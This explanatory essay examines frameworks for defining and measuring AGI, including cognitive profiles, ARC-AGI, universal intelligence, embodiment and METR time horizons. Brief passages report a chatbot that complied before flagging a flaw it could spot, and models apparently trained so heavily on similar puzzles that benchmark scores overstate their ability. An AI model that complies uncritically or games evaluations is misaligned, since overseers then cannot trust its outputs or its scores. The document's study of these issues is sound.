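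The taxonomy doesn't list creativity as a faculty, because people disagree about what makes a new idea good, but it covers some of what creativity requires, such as switching between ways of thinking. It also leaves out propensities, meaning what a system tends to do, not what it can do. The chatbot that made a change and then called it a bad idea may have had a problem of this kind, since it could spot the fault when asked but tended to comply first.

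### How the protocol works

A tester first assembles a large set of tasks for each faculty, and each task should target a particular ability. The questions should be private, or "held out", so that no system has seen the answers. Private questions are harder for outsiders to check, so Burnell and colleagues want an independent third party to audit the tasks and the results.

The tasks should also vary in difficulty and include some that are easy for people but hard for AI systems. They should vary in format, for example by mixing multiple-choice and open questions, because a quirk of one format can raise or lower scores for reasons unrelated to the ability being tested.

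Next, a large sample of people does the same tasks with the same instructions, worked examples (if there are any), way of responding and tools. Without this step, a score of 80% is hard to interpret, since most people might score 95% or only 40%.

The tester then scores the system and every person on each faculty, and finds the system's percentile for each. The ten percentiles form the system's cognitive profile.

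The simplest way to get a faculty score is to combine the results of its tasks directly. Burnell and colleagues suggest that item response theory might work better. This is a family of statistical models that estimate the ability of each test-taker and the difficulty of each question together. In the simplest version, a test-taker with ability θ answers a question of difficulty *b* correctly with probability

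$$P(\text{correct}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta - b)}}$$

The probability of a correct answer is 50% when ability equals difficulty and about 73% when ability is one unit higher. Researchers can use the model to compare test-takers who answered different questions. But it gives each question the same difficulty for every test-taker, which is awkward if some questions are easy for people and hard for AI.

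Each percentile also needs a margin of error, because tasks may be badly written or fail to isolate the faculty, and a language model can give very different results when it repeats the same task. Testers following this protocol would have to run many tasks repeatedly to estimate that variation. Reynolds criticised the CHC-based score for testing each system only once.

The size of the human sample also matters. With 400 people, a percentile near the middle has a margin of error of about five points either way, because chance affects who takes part. A system measured at the 52nd percentile might therefore be below the median.

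### Three hypothetical profiles

The paper describes three possible profiles. In the first, a system scores below the human median on at least one faculty. Burnell and colleagues expect such a system to struggle in some real situations, however good it is at everything else. For instance, a system that couldn't plan would probably have trouble with long tasks.

The second system scores above the median on all ten faculties, which few people in the sample would do. It would probably do well in many real situations.

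The third scores at the 99th percentile of the human sample on all ten faculties. Burnell and colleagues say even this result would need further scrutiny before anyone drew conclusions from it, because no practical sample captures the full range of human ability. A representative sample of 1,000 adults will probably not include a leading mathematician or an outstanding diplomat. The top of the range also depends on very few people, since only four in a sample of 400 score above the 99th percentile.

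Requiring the system to match the best score in the sample on every faculty would be somewhat stricter. But that score comes from a single person, and it is hard to estimate how much the score would change with a different sample. The paper is slightly inconsistent here. In the caption under its third example, the system beats the sample maximum, but in the text it is at the 99th percentile.

All three systems are invented, and so are the human scores in the charts. The paper doesn't score any real system.

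### Changes from the 2023 levels

Morris and Legg co-wrote both the 2023 levels and the new paper, which presents the levels as a first step. The levels did not specify which tasks to use. The taxonomy partly settles that choice by listing the abilities the tasks must cover, but someone still has to write the tasks.

The new protocol doesn't assign an overall level, so testers don't have to decide how many tasks count as "most" unless someone needs a single verdict.

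The percentiles in the two schemes are also based on different groups. An Exceptional AGI has to reach the 99th percentile of adults who have the relevant skill, while the third hypothetical system is at the 99th percentile of a much broader sample. The 99th percentile of the broader sample is easier to reach on a specialised task such as writing software, which most adults can't do at all.

Morris and colleagues wanted tests to resemble work that people value. Burnell and colleagues leave this to separate evaluations, which test a system on the actual work it will do. They expect cognitive tests to help explain why a system fails, and tests on real work to guide decisions about deployment. They think each faculty matters for real work but acknowledge that researchers still need to show this. Their paper also has no equivalent of the 2023 autonomy scale.

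### The Kaggle competition

Good tests already exist for parts of perception, problem solving and world knowledge, though many of them are public. To fill some of the gaps, Google DeepMind held a competition with Kaggle, a Google-owned website for data-science contests. Entrants had from 17 March to 16 April 2026 to design tests for learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions or social cognition, the five faculties that Burnell and colleagues considered least well covered. The prizes totalled $200,000, with $10,000 for each of the best two entries per faculty and $25,000 for each of the best four overall.

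One of the four grand prizes went to GAUGE, a metacognition benchmark by two researchers at the AI company Eros GenAI. According to their company's press release, *Eros GenAI Researchers Win Grand Prize* (Eros Innovation, 2026), GAUGE tests how accurately a model judges its own confidence and whether it declines to answer when it is unsure. The researchers ran it on eight models with questions in mathematics, logic and factual knowledge. The press release gives no scores and mentions no human comparison.

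A betting game shows why stated confidence isn't enough. zxsimon, in *Designing Games for LLMs (and winning a DeepMind hackathon)*, describes considering such a game for the same competition. Suppose a model wins $1 for a correct answer, loses $4 for a wrong one and gets nothing if it declines. If its chance of being right is *p*, its expected gain from answering is

$$p \times 1 - (1 - p) \times 4 = 5p - 4$$

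This is positive only if *p* is above 80%. If a model reports 60% confidence and answers anyway, either it is taking a bad bet or the reported figure doesn't match the confidence it acts on. A tester can vary the size of the loss to find the point at which the model stops answering, and infer its confidence from that. The inference assumes that the model acts to maximise its expected winnings.

zxsimon and a teammate won a prize for executive functions with Turn Bench, a set of simple games. They kept the rules easy and gave each game a clear winning strategy, so that a loss would reveal something about the player's decisions and not just confusion about the rules. In one group of games, the player either gathers resources by hand or spends several turns building a farm that produces them automatically. The goal changes partway through, and the player may have to abandon the original plan.

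In one game, a Claude Haiku model spent five days on a farm that could no longer be finished in time. It wrote that this was a critical mistake, but decided it had to finish what it had started and kept building. This is a fairly clear failure of cognitive flexibility, since the model had already identified the problem.

The other games are battles between creatures whose strengths the player must discover. A Qwen model found an ideal match-up on its third turn but spent about ten more turns checking alternatives already known to be worse. By the time it committed, the strengths had reversed, and it didn't explore again. zxsimon attributes this to poor working memory and poor flexibility together. The taxonomy classes both abilities as executive functions, so the game targets that faculty well enough, but it doesn't show which ability failed.

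Five people tried the battle games and found them trivial. That suggests a gap between people and some models, but it falls far short of the human baseline the protocol requires. With five people, a system's percentile could only be a multiple of 20. zxsimon also acknowledges that the games don't closely match any real use and that the scores may not hold up when the prompts change.

Nobody seems to have published a full profile of a real system yet. Google's *We’re launching Humanity’s First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon* describes a later benchmark of 544 elementary questions with text and images. The benchmark tests whether a model answers correctly every time, even when the wording changes slightly, which could help testers estimate how much a model's results vary. But the announcement doesn't relate the benchmark's 20 "foundational capabilities" to the ten faculties, and the benchmark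 doesn't give human percentiles.

Other researchers have used the taxonomy without the protocol's human comparison. *Gubernaut* (2026), for example, describes a controller that regulates emotion-like states in AI agents, and uses the ten faculties to record which parts of an agent's cognition the controller affects. The paper compares agents with and without the controller, so its results can't show how either version compares with people.

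## Choosing tasks to stand for general ability

All of these frameworks judge general ability from a limited set of tasks. Nobody has a list of all cognitive tasks from which to draw a random sample, as a pollster can draw voters from an electoral roll. It also isn't clear what counts as a single task. Translation could be one task, or a separate task for each pair of languages, or for each kind of document in each pair.

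Suppose a test has five tasks: translation, arithmetic, summarising reports, planning a trip and settling a dispute. A system passes the first three, so its pass rate is 60%. The testers then divide translation into five tasks, one per language, and the system passes them all, which raises its pass rate to seven out of nine, or 78%. If they had instead divided trip planning into five tasks, and the system had failed them all, it would have passed three out of nine, or 33%. Under a rule that requires passing a majority of tasks, the system qualifies with the first two lists but not with the third.

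In general, if a system passes *k* tasks out of *n*, dividing one passed task into *m* passed tasks gives the first pass rate below, and dividing one failed task into *m* failed tasks gives the second:

$$\frac{k+m-1}{n+m-1} \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{k}{n+m-1}$$

As *m* grows, the first approaches 100% and the second 0%. A requirement to pass "90% of cognitive tasks" therefore means very little until someone specifies which tasks are on the list.

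Grouping tasks under abilities, as Hendrycks and colleagues do, helps with this, because adding memory tasks doesn't have to make memory count for more. But the score still depends on how the abilities are divided. They count memory storage and memory retrieval as two abilities worth 10 points each, and GPT-5 earned 0 and 4. If they had counted memory as one ability, with each half worth 5 points, GPT-5 would have earned 2 points for it and 55 out of 90 overall, which is 61% instead of 57%.

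### Failing a test and passing one

If a system can't do something that most people can do, that is evidence that it isn't an AGI, and under a definition that requires every such task, it is proof. Passing a finite list of tasks is much weaker evidence that a system is an AGI. Gary Marcus proposed five tests, which include understanding a film, understanding a novel, writing a bug-free 10,000-line program and cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen. Morris and colleagues think that failing some of these tests may show that a system isn't an AGI, but they doubt that passing all five would show that it is one.

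Passing a test would be stronger evidence of general ability if the tasks were drawn at random from a complete list. If a system passed all 100 tasks in such a sample, a tester could be about 95% confident that it would pass at least 97% of the list, since 0.97 to the power of 100 is about 0.05. This calculation isn't valid for tasks that a committee chose because they were interesting or easy to grade.

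Short tests are a better measure of general ability in people than in programs. Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, points out that nobody is born knowing chess, so a person who plays well must have used a general ability to learn, which they could also have used to acquire many other skills. A chess program's skill may come entirely from its programmers, in which case its results are no evidence of what else it could learn.

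### Adding new tasks every year

Morris and colleagues call their growing set of test tasks a "living benchmark". A system would also have to do well on tasks added later, and they expect that any undiscovered failures will eventually be too specialised to matter in practice.

Replacing tasks over time makes it harder for developers to train for the test and removes tasks that have become too easy. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) tracks the best scores on major benchmarks from 2020 to 2025 and finds that they rose on every benchmark, passing 90% at different times. Once all the leading models score close to the maximum, a benchmark can no longer distinguish them.

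When a test's tasks change, scores from different years are no longer comparable. If one model scores 80% on the 2026 version and another scores 70% on the 2028 version, the second model may be worse or the test may be harder. Testers could run the old model on the new tasks, if its developer still offers it. They could also keep some tasks the same in every version, but those are the tasks most likely to end up in training data.

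Adding new tasks can also bias the benchmark. If testers look for tasks that current systems fail, the benchmark gradually overrepresents machines' weaknesses, and a score of 50% no longer means that a system can do half of what people can do.

### Counting every possible task

Legg and Hutter (2007) avoid choosing tasks by including all of them. *Universal Intelligence* defines intelligence as an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". The agent chooses actions, and the environment responds with observations and a reward, a number that measures success. In one of their examples, the agent guesses how many heads will come up when two coins are tossed, sees the coins land, and wins a dollar if it guessed correctly. They think nearly any game or test fits this pattern.

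Their measure of an agent's intelligence is

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V_{\mu}^{\pi}$$

Here π is the agent and μ is an environment. *E* is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1. *V* is the agent's expected total reward in that environment. *K* is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. Each extra bit halves the environment's weight.

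For example, two environments with complexities of 3 and 10 bits have weights of 1/8 and 1/1,024. An agent with an expected reward of 0.8 in the simpler environment and 0 in the other gets a weighted total of 0.1. If the two rewards are swapped, the total is only about 0.0008.

Some environments have to count for more than others, because nobody can give equal weight to infinitely many. Legg and Hutter favour simple ones because of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the data. Asked to continue 2, 4, 6, 8, most people answer 10. The formula 2*k*⁴ − 20*k*³ + 70*k*² − 98*k* + 48 also fits those four numbers, but it gives 58 next. Agents that expect 10 score higher when simple environments count for more.

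IBM's chess computer Deep Blue would score very low on this measure because it can only play chess, which is one fairly complex environment among infinitely many. A basic program that records which actions have led to reward would score higher. The measure also solves the splitting problem, since the weights come from program lengths and nobody has to decide how to divide up the list.

Nobody can compute the score exactly. Confirming that a program is the shortest would require ruling out every shorter one, and there is no general way to tell whether a program that is still running will ever finish. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, call the measure "only asymptotically computable", meaning that longer and longer calculations can approach the true value, but no practical test can reach it.

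Legg and Hutter don't think this makes the definition useless. They compare it with the definition of randomness. If mathematicians defined a random sequence as one that passes every statistical test people have tried, someone could construct a sequence with a hidden pattern that counted as random. Legg and Hutter would rather have a correct definition and imperfect tests. This is a good defence of the definition, but anyone who wants to test a real system still has to choose the tasks.

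The dependence on a reference machine is more damaging. The reference machine is in effect the programming language that the measure uses, and the length of a program depends on its language. Switching languages changes every complexity by at most a fixed number of bits, the length of a translator between the two. This change is harmless for many purposes, but here a difference of 20 bits changes a weight by a factor of about a million.

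Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, show that any behaviour a computer can carry out, including doing nothing, can score as close to the maximum as one likes if the reference machine is chosen to suit it. On the chosen machine, a very short program produces an environment that acts normally as long as the agent sticks to that behaviour, but gives no reward ever again once the agent departs from it. Leike and Hutter consider such machines unnatural, but nobody has found a satisfactory rule for which machines are natural. Requiring a short translator to some standard machine still leaves the standard machine to be chosen.

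Some papers also object to the weights themselves. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) points out that almost all environments have a complexity above 100 bits, while the score depends almost entirely on the rest. Preparing a tax return would probably contribute almost nothing to the score. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports the attempt to relate intelligence to decisions in many environments but rejects the use of Occam's razor to justify the formula.

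The measure would also be an odd way to define AGI, because it isn't based on people. Legg and Hutter suggest that humans might not score very high compared with some learning algorithms, since much of the brain is specialised for information from the human senses.

### Learning new tasks efficiently

In his 2019 paper, Chollet, then at Google, argues that measuring skill is a mistake, because developers can make a system as skilled as they like at a known task by building in knowledge or training it on enough data. He defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, taking into account its prior knowledge, its experience, the range of tasks and how far each task differs from what it has seen before.

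Suppose two systems reach the same standard at an unfamiliar board game, one after 20 games and the other after 20 million. They would score equally on a test of skill, but Chollet would rate the first as far more intelligent if both began with the same knowledge. If the first system's designers had built in a strategy for that type of game, its learning in 20 games would be much weaker evidence of intelligence.

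*On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a reply written as a dialogue, doubts that this efficiency in learning is all people mean by intelligence, but accepts that it is one sign of intelligence. That seems right, because a doctor who became excellent slowly is still worth consulting, and many definitions of AGI are about whether a system can do the work.

Chollet's approach also requires testers to choose tasks. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) defines AGI as the ability to learn any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. Chollet co-founded the foundation, which runs contests and tests based on his ideas. Listing every skill a human can learn is as hard as listing "most cognitive tasks", so testers still need a sample of new skills.

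### The rise in ARC-AGI-2 scores

The foundation's benchmarks began with puzzles that Chollet published in 2019. The test-taker sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. The puzzles require only basic ideas such as counting, symmetry and the persistence of objects, not language or specialised knowledge. Each puzzle has its own rule, so memorising old answers shouldn't help.

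The first version of the test had weaknesses. *ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2025) reports that entrants in a 2020 contest together solved 49% of the hidden puzzles, mostly by having computers search through huge numbers of possible programs. The organisers also used the same 100 hidden puzzles in four contests and gave entrants about 10,000 scores on them, which could have helped teams tune their programs to those puzzles.

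ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, has puzzles that combine several rules. In one, the solver has to crop the picture to a framed area, resize the coloured shapes and place each one in the hole of the same shape inside the frame. At least two members of the public solved each puzzle in the test sets. In May 2025 OpenAI's o3 model, at a medium setting, scored 53% on the first version of the benchmark and 3% on the second, a score Chollet and colleagues considered too low to distinguish from luck. The score fell because the test had changed, which shows the problem with comparing results across versions of a benchmark that is updated over time.

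Scores then rose quickly, sometimes nearly doubling from one model release to the next, according to *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (2026). The best entry in the 2025 contest reached 24%, as Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026) report in *ARC Prize 2025*, but entrants had limited computing power. In December 2025 the start-up Poetiq reached 75% on the public puzzles with OpenAI's GPT-5.2, according to The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* (2025). That score isn't directly comparable with scores on hidden puzzles. In 2026 the best scores passed 90%.

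The ARC Prize Foundation thinks part of this progress is real. Models that reason step by step before answering can adapt to new problems in a way earlier models couldn't, and the foundation sees the success of AI programming tools as confirmation. ARC Prize (2025) also credited some of the progress to "refinement loops", in which a system repeatedly improves its attempt at a puzzle, but added that AGI still needed new ideas.

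The foundation also believes that developers had, deliberately or not, trained their models on so many similar puzzles that the hidden ones were no longer very new. A model can invent puzzles, solve them, check its answers automatically and learn from the reasoning that worked, millions of times over. It would then have memorised ways of reasoning about such puzzles instead of the answers. This would be a more sophisticated way of gaining skill from large amounts of training, which the benchmark was designed to prevent.

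Its evidence comes from a test of Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think. Models receive the grids as numbers, and the foundation's prompt mentioned neither ARC-AGI nor which number stood for which colour. But in its reasoning the model correctly called 3 green and 6 magenta. This is good evidence that it had seen ARC-AGI material in training. It doesn't show how much that exposure contributed to the score, because a model could learn the colour code from a few web pages. A better test would give the same model equally difficult puzzles in an unfamiliar format and measure how far its score falls.

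Chollet's own definition is also hard to apply here, since companies rarely disclose what they trained their models on. The headline scores count correct answers, and outsiders don't know how much experience to divide them by. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) concludes that how a system matches human performance matters more than whether it does.

*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* raises the separate concern that these benchmarks may measure aptitude for one type of puzzle rather than general intelligence. If so, even a high score achieved without special training would show only that a system is good at that type of puzzle.

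The foundation has responded with a new test, the games of ARC-AGI-3, and describes the gap between AI and human ability as "definitionally a moving target". Sceptics can reasonably call this moving the goalposts. Chollet answered that charge in 2019 by arguing that people confuse the intelligence of the researchers who build a chess program with that of the program itself. His argument is convincing for chess programs, but less so for a model that solves puzzles its developers have never seen.

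A series that replaces each test once models pass it also needs a way to recognise success. In Legg's proposed test, a system qualifies as minimal AGI if teams of people can't find a weakness in it after months of trying.

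## Physical and long tasks left out of the batteries

The main AGI frameworks use sets of tasks to represent general ability, but these sets leave out most physical work and include few tasks that would take a person more than an hour or two.

### What the frameworks exclude

Morris and colleagues treat physical skills as an optional addition to a system's generality, but their table has no place to record them because the general column covers only non-physical tasks. Two systems that did equally well on those tasks would get the same level, even if only one of them could also lay bricks.

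Hendrycks and colleagues leave out motor skills and touch because they want to measure the mind and not its "actuators or sensors". An actuator is a part that produces movement, such as a motor in a robot's arm. Some of their tasks still come close to physical skill. In one, the system looks at a picture of an open suitcase and picks the path the zip should follow. In another, it uses a mouse to draw as many circles as it can in 20 seconds. They list the absence of bodily skills as a limitation. They use a separate term, "Replacement AI", for a system that does almost all tasks, including physical ones, better and more cheaply than people.

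Burnell and colleagues do list motor control, the ability to control a body or a robot's actuators, as part of their generation faculty. They leave touch, smell and temperature sensing undeveloped because it is unclear how much these matter for intelligent behaviour, though they think all three could help a system that cooks or works in manufacturing. A chatbot without a body would fail every motor task, so its generation score would depend heavily on how many of these tasks the tester included. If there were none, it might score well above the human median.

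A few frameworks do cover physical ability. The OECD has separate scales for manipulation and robots, and the harder Metaculus question requires a robot to assemble a model car. OpenAI's charter is less clear, since "most economically valuable work" could include plumbing and nursing. Morris and colleagues infer that OpenAI didn't mean to include robotics, because it closed its robotics division in 2021. The closure is weak evidence, since a company can close a division for many reasons. Either way, a system with no physical abilities could meet the charter's definition if more than half of economically valuable work is non-physical.

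### Can testers separate the mind from the body?

The argument for leaving out physical tasks is roughly that intelligence doesn't require a working body, since a paralysed person who can't lift a cup is still intelligent. Testers can therefore assess a system's mind separately. The argument also holds that robots lag behind chatbots because motors, batteries and mechanical hands are hard to build, and that these hardware limits shouldn't determine whether a system counts as generally intelligent.

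The strongest argument for leaving out physical tasks is that requiring them would exclude people with paralysis. If applied to people, a definition that required cooking a meal with one's own hands would have excluded the physicist Stephen Hawking for most of his career.

But the same reasoning applies to blind and deaf people, and Hendrycks and colleagues still test vision and hearing. A system that can't process images or sound loses most of the 20 points for visual and auditory processing, and more for working memory, so it can't be an AGI under their definition. They could fairly reply that they are testing how well a system interprets an image, not how good its camera is. But testers could also separate how well a system controls a hand from how good the hand is.

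This is also why "actuators" is a poor description of what they leave out. Two people with equally healthy hands can differ greatly in how well they play the piano, mostly because one's brain has learned to control her fingers and the other's hasn't. Burnell and colleagues are more careful and write that carrying out an action can be "at least partly decoupled" from deciding which action to take. A chess player decides on a move and then pushes the piece, and how gracefully she pushes it doesn't affect the game. The two are much harder to separate for a surgeon, who decides how hard to press while she is cutting.

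The claim that robotics lags for its own reasons needs evidence that the cause is mechanical. A lag alone doesn't justify leaving an ability out. For example, GPT-5 scored zero on long-term memory storage, but that ability still has a tenth of the weight in the score from Hendrycks and colleagues.

### The reply from embodied cognition

Some philosophers and cognitive scientists hold that thinking depends on having a body that acts in the world. This view, called embodied cognition, has a weaker and a stronger form, with different consequences for a test of AGI.

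The weaker form is that a machine may need a body to learn enough about the world, as a child learns what "heavy" and "slippery" mean by picking things up and dropping them. Morris and colleagues accept that this may be true for some cognitive tasks, and that a body may then be critical to some paths towards AGI. They still don't need to add physical tasks to the test, because a system that can't acquire the necessary knowledge without a body will fail the cognitive tasks.

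The results so far are mixed. The version of GPT-4 that Hendrycks and colleagues tested could neither see nor move, yet it earned both points for common sense, partly by answering questions about everyday physical situations. So a system can learn a good deal about the physical world from text. But in 2025 the best models were only slightly better than chance at spotting physically implausible videos, despite training on a vast amount of writing about how objects fall and collide. That test doesn't require a model to move, so a lack of visual skill could explain the result as easily as the lack of a body.

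The stronger form of embodied cognition holds that skilled movement is part of intelligence. The psychologist Howard Gardner, for example, lists bodily skill as one of several intelligences. No experiment can settle whether a dancer's skill counts as intelligence, because the disagreement is about what the word means. Someone who defines AGI by "cognitive tasks" has chosen a meaning that excludes bodily skill, which is acceptable as long as readers don't assume that a system that meets the definition could also do a builder's job.

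### Making coffee in a stranger's kitchen

Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak proposed a test in which a robot enters an unfamiliar home and makes a cup of coffee. In Gary Marcus's harder variant, the kitchen test, the robot has to work as a competent cook in any kitchen. Morris and colleagues note that the kitchen test requires a robot body, unlike most definitions of AGI.

Much of the difficulty in making the coffee is cognitive. The robot has to guess which cupboard holds the coffee, work out how to open an unfamiliar coffee machine, and notice that the water tank is empty. People do all this without thinking of it as an intellectual achievement. The home has to be unfamiliar because a vending machine can already make coffee in a place built for the purpose.

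However, a failure is hard to interpret. If the robot drops the mug, the cause may be a failure of perception, such as misjudging where the handle was, or a grip that was too weak.

Testers could separate these causes by having a person take over either the thinking or the moving. In the first case, a person would operate the same robot remotely, using only its camera feed. If she can make the coffee and the AI can't, the hardware is good enough and the AI is responsible for the failure. If she fails too, the result is little evidence about the AI. In the second case, the AI would direct a human helper who wears a camera and follows spoken instructions literally. A system that could guide the helper through an unfamiliar kitchen would have shown nearly every ability the coffee test requires except movement. A paralysed cook could pass this version, so it also avoids the strongest objection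 to including physical tasks.

### What robots can do now

According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, robots still struggle in unstructured environments, meaning places that nobody has arranged to suit them. The exception is autonomous vehicles, which are now deployed on a mass scale and have promising early safety records.

Both findings fit a partly cognitive explanation. Robotic arms have worked for decades in factories, where each part arrives in the same position every time. Such an arm would be just as strong in a home, but objects there change places from day to day, and the arm mainly lacks the ability to perceive the scene and adapt to it. Household work also requires better hardware, since a hand that folds shirts and cracks eggs needs a finer sense of touch than one that lifts car doors.

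The success of self-driving cars suggests that mechanics matter too. A car is easy to control, with a steering wheel, an accelerator and a brake, and engineers had perfected it long before they tried to automate it, so the hardware was not an obstacle when AI learned to handle busy streets. But roads also have lanes, signs and rules that kitchens don't, and developers have collected enormous amounts of driving data, so the comparison can't show how much of the remaining gap is mechanical. Still, it makes the claim that robots lag only because of their bodies hard to defend, and the argument for exclusion depends on that claim.

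### How little long work the batteries contain

A competent cook also has to keep working for a whole shift, remember which orders are waiting and recover when the sauce burns. Batteries of mental tests leave out most of these abilities as well, even though the arguments about bodies don't apply to them.

Most items in the battery from Hendrycks and colleagues would take a person between a few seconds and a few minutes. The fluency tasks usually have a limit of 60 seconds. In the longest task, the system watches a film of up to three hours and answers questions about it, but produces no work of its own.

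Planning is worth 1 point out of 100, which GPT-5 earned. In the example task, the system plans a 14-day trip to three European cities, given which pairs of cities have direct flights and when the traveller has to meet a friend. It must also reach 90% on two planning benchmarks. The content of the task matters more than its low weight, because the system only has to write the plan. It never has to notice that the plan no longer works, for example after a flight is cancelled.

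The memory tasks come closer to testing long work, because a system has to retain information through days' worth of other experiences. A system that can't do this will struggle with any project that outlasts a single session, unless its developers add some form of memory. Long work also takes more than memory, since an assistant who remembers every instruction may still spend a week on the wrong problem.

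The taxonomy by Burnell and colleagues includes more of the abilities that long tasks require, such as sustaining attention, keeping a goal in mind, and noticing and correcting errors. But a tester can measure each of these with a short task.

### Why errors accumulate

A short test can make two very different systems look alike. Suppose a task has *n* steps, a single mistake ruins it, and the system gets each step right with probability *p*, regardless of what happened before. The chance of completing the task is

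$$P(\text{success}) = p^n$$

A system that is 99% reliable at each step completes a task of 100 steps 37% of the time. At 99.9% per step, the figure is 90%. On a test of 50 separate steps, both systems would usually miss at most one, so the tester could easily fail to tell them apart.

The same formula gives the length of task that a system completes half the time. That length is about 69 steps at 99% accuracy per step and about 693 steps at 99.9%. Cutting the error rate to a tenth therefore lets the system complete tasks about ten times as long with the same success rate, even though single-step accuracy rises by less than one percentage point.

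The formula underestimates the chance of success if the system can recover from mistakes. Suppose it makes a mistake on 1% of steps but fixes nine out of ten of these mistakes before they do any harm. Only 0.1% of steps then lead to failure, and the chance of finishing 100 steps is back up to about 90%. Programmers often rely on this kind of recovery, because a program that doesn't run usually produces an error message. An architect's drawing produces no such message, so someone has to inspect it to notice that a staircase leads into a wall.

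A model also has to correct the mistakes it detects. Better error detection would not have helped the Claude Haiku model that identified its farm as a critical mistake and then kept building it.

The formula can also go wrong because mistakes aren't independent. A system that misunderstands its instructions in the first minute may carry out every later step perfectly and still produce something useless. If a system can never do one step of a task, repeating the attempt won't help, however reliable it is at the other steps.

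### METR's time horizons

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the best-known measurements of how success falls as tasks get longer. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task that it would complete in half its attempts. Length is measured by how long a skilled person takes to do the task, not how long the model takes, which is usually several times shorter when it succeeds.

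To find the horizon, METR first pays people to do the tasks and averages the times of those who succeed. For some tasks it relies on estimates instead. The people are professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity with about five years of experience on average. METR then runs the model on over a hundred tasks and fits a curve that relates its success to human working time. The curve has roughly this form, where *t* is the human time for a task, *h* is the 50% horizon and β sets how steeply success falls:

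$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

If *h* is two hours and β is 1, the model succeeds on 50% of two-hour tasks, 80% of half-hour tasks and 20% of eight-hour tasks.

GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes on METR's original tasks. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) re-estimated the horizons of 14 models on a larger set of tasks, and GPT-5's rose to 3 hours 34 minutes. METR found that the new estimates generally fell within the old margins of error, which shows how wide those margins were. In March 2026 it corrected a statistical mistake that had affected its measurements.

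In May 2026 METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, with a horizon of at least 16 hours, and warned that its current tasks can't reliably measure longer horizons. If a model succeeds at nearly every task, its horizon must be longer than the longest tasks, and measuring it precisely would require even longer ones. By August METR had added no later model to the chart.

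METR gives one result that helps to test the simple account of accumulating errors. Among tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third and had mixed results on the rest. METR normally runs a model six times on each task. If GPT-5 had really had a 50% chance on every task of this length, it would have got the same result all six times on only about 3% of them:

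$$2 \times \left(\frac{1}{2}\right)^6 = \frac{1}{32} \approx 3\%$$

The actual share was about two-thirds, so a task's length is only a rough guide to whether a model will complete it. The task's contents matter a great deal, and a longer task is more likely to include something the model can't do at all.

### What a time horizon leaves out

A 50% success rate is far too low for most jobs. METR also publishes horizons for 80% success but not for 99%, because measuring those would require many more tasks, and the tasks would have to be very short. Broken tasks would also distort the result. If 1 task in 100 had a faulty answer key, even a perfect system would score only 99%.

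If the chance of failure were the same in every minute of work, the formula for accumulating errors would give a model a 99% horizon about 1/69 as long as its 50% horizon. A model with a 50% horizon of 16 hours would then be 99% reliable only on tasks of up to about 14 minutes. GPT-5's results show that this assumption is too simple, so the real figure could be quite different, but it would surely be much shorter than 16 hours.

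The tasks are mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR has found similar growth in other fields, but the horizons themselves have very different lengths, and it expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by factors of ten, a hundred or more. The human times also come from people who are new to the project. An employee who already knows the code might finish a two-hour task much faster, so a model with an eight-hour horizon can't necessarily do what an experienced employee does in a day.

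METR's tasks are also cleaner than most jobs. They have complete instructions and a result that a computer can check, and they rarely involve other people. METR found that AI agents did worse on messier tasks. Their results also dropped substantially when METR judged the work as a whole instead of by automatic tests, which a program can pass even if it is too badly organised to use.

A task counts as long only if it is one connected piece of work. METR doesn't count a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could do them at the same time. A long debugging job can't be divided this way, because each repair reveals a new problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers the earlier ones.

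### Paid projects

The Remote Labor Index (RLI) tests AI agents on freelance projects that clients had paid for. According to Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index*, it has 240 projects from 23 kinds of work, including architecture, video animation and data analysis. The projects represent more than 6,000 hours of professional work, an average of about 25 hours each.

The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes a test in which an agent has to complete a whole project. Human evaluators compare the result with a paid professional's work on the same project. The main figure, the automation rate, is the share of projects on which the AI's work is at least as good as the professional's.

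The best agent scored 2.5% when the index came out, which Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index* describes as near the floor. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* reports later scores of 4.17% for Claude Opus 4.6, 6.3% for GPT-5.5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 16.1% for Claude Fable 5. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 464*, dates the rise from 2.5% to 16.1% to between October 2025 and July 2026. Some of the rise may be due to stronger agent tools, which the Center for AI Safety used for the three newest models.

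An automation rate of 16.1% means that the agent succeeded on about 39 of the 240 projects, not that it has 16% of a professional's ability. A second professional wouldn't match the first every time either, so the human score on this scale is below 100%, but nobody knows how far below. The evaluators could find out by hiring another freelancer for some of the projects and grading the work the same way.

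GDPval, a benchmark that OpenAI released in September 2025, covers tasks from 44 occupations. Professionals compare an AI's document, spreadsheet or presentation with one made by an experienced person in the same occupation, without knowing which is which. In OpenAI's first results, the best model's work was rated at least as good as the person's in just under half of the comparisons. A month later, the best agent on the RLI scored 2.5%.

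Both benchmarks consist of paid work, but the choice of tasks and the way of judging them can greatly affect how close AI seems to human level. GDPval leans towards office documents, which suit language models, while many RLI projects involve 3D design, sound or video.

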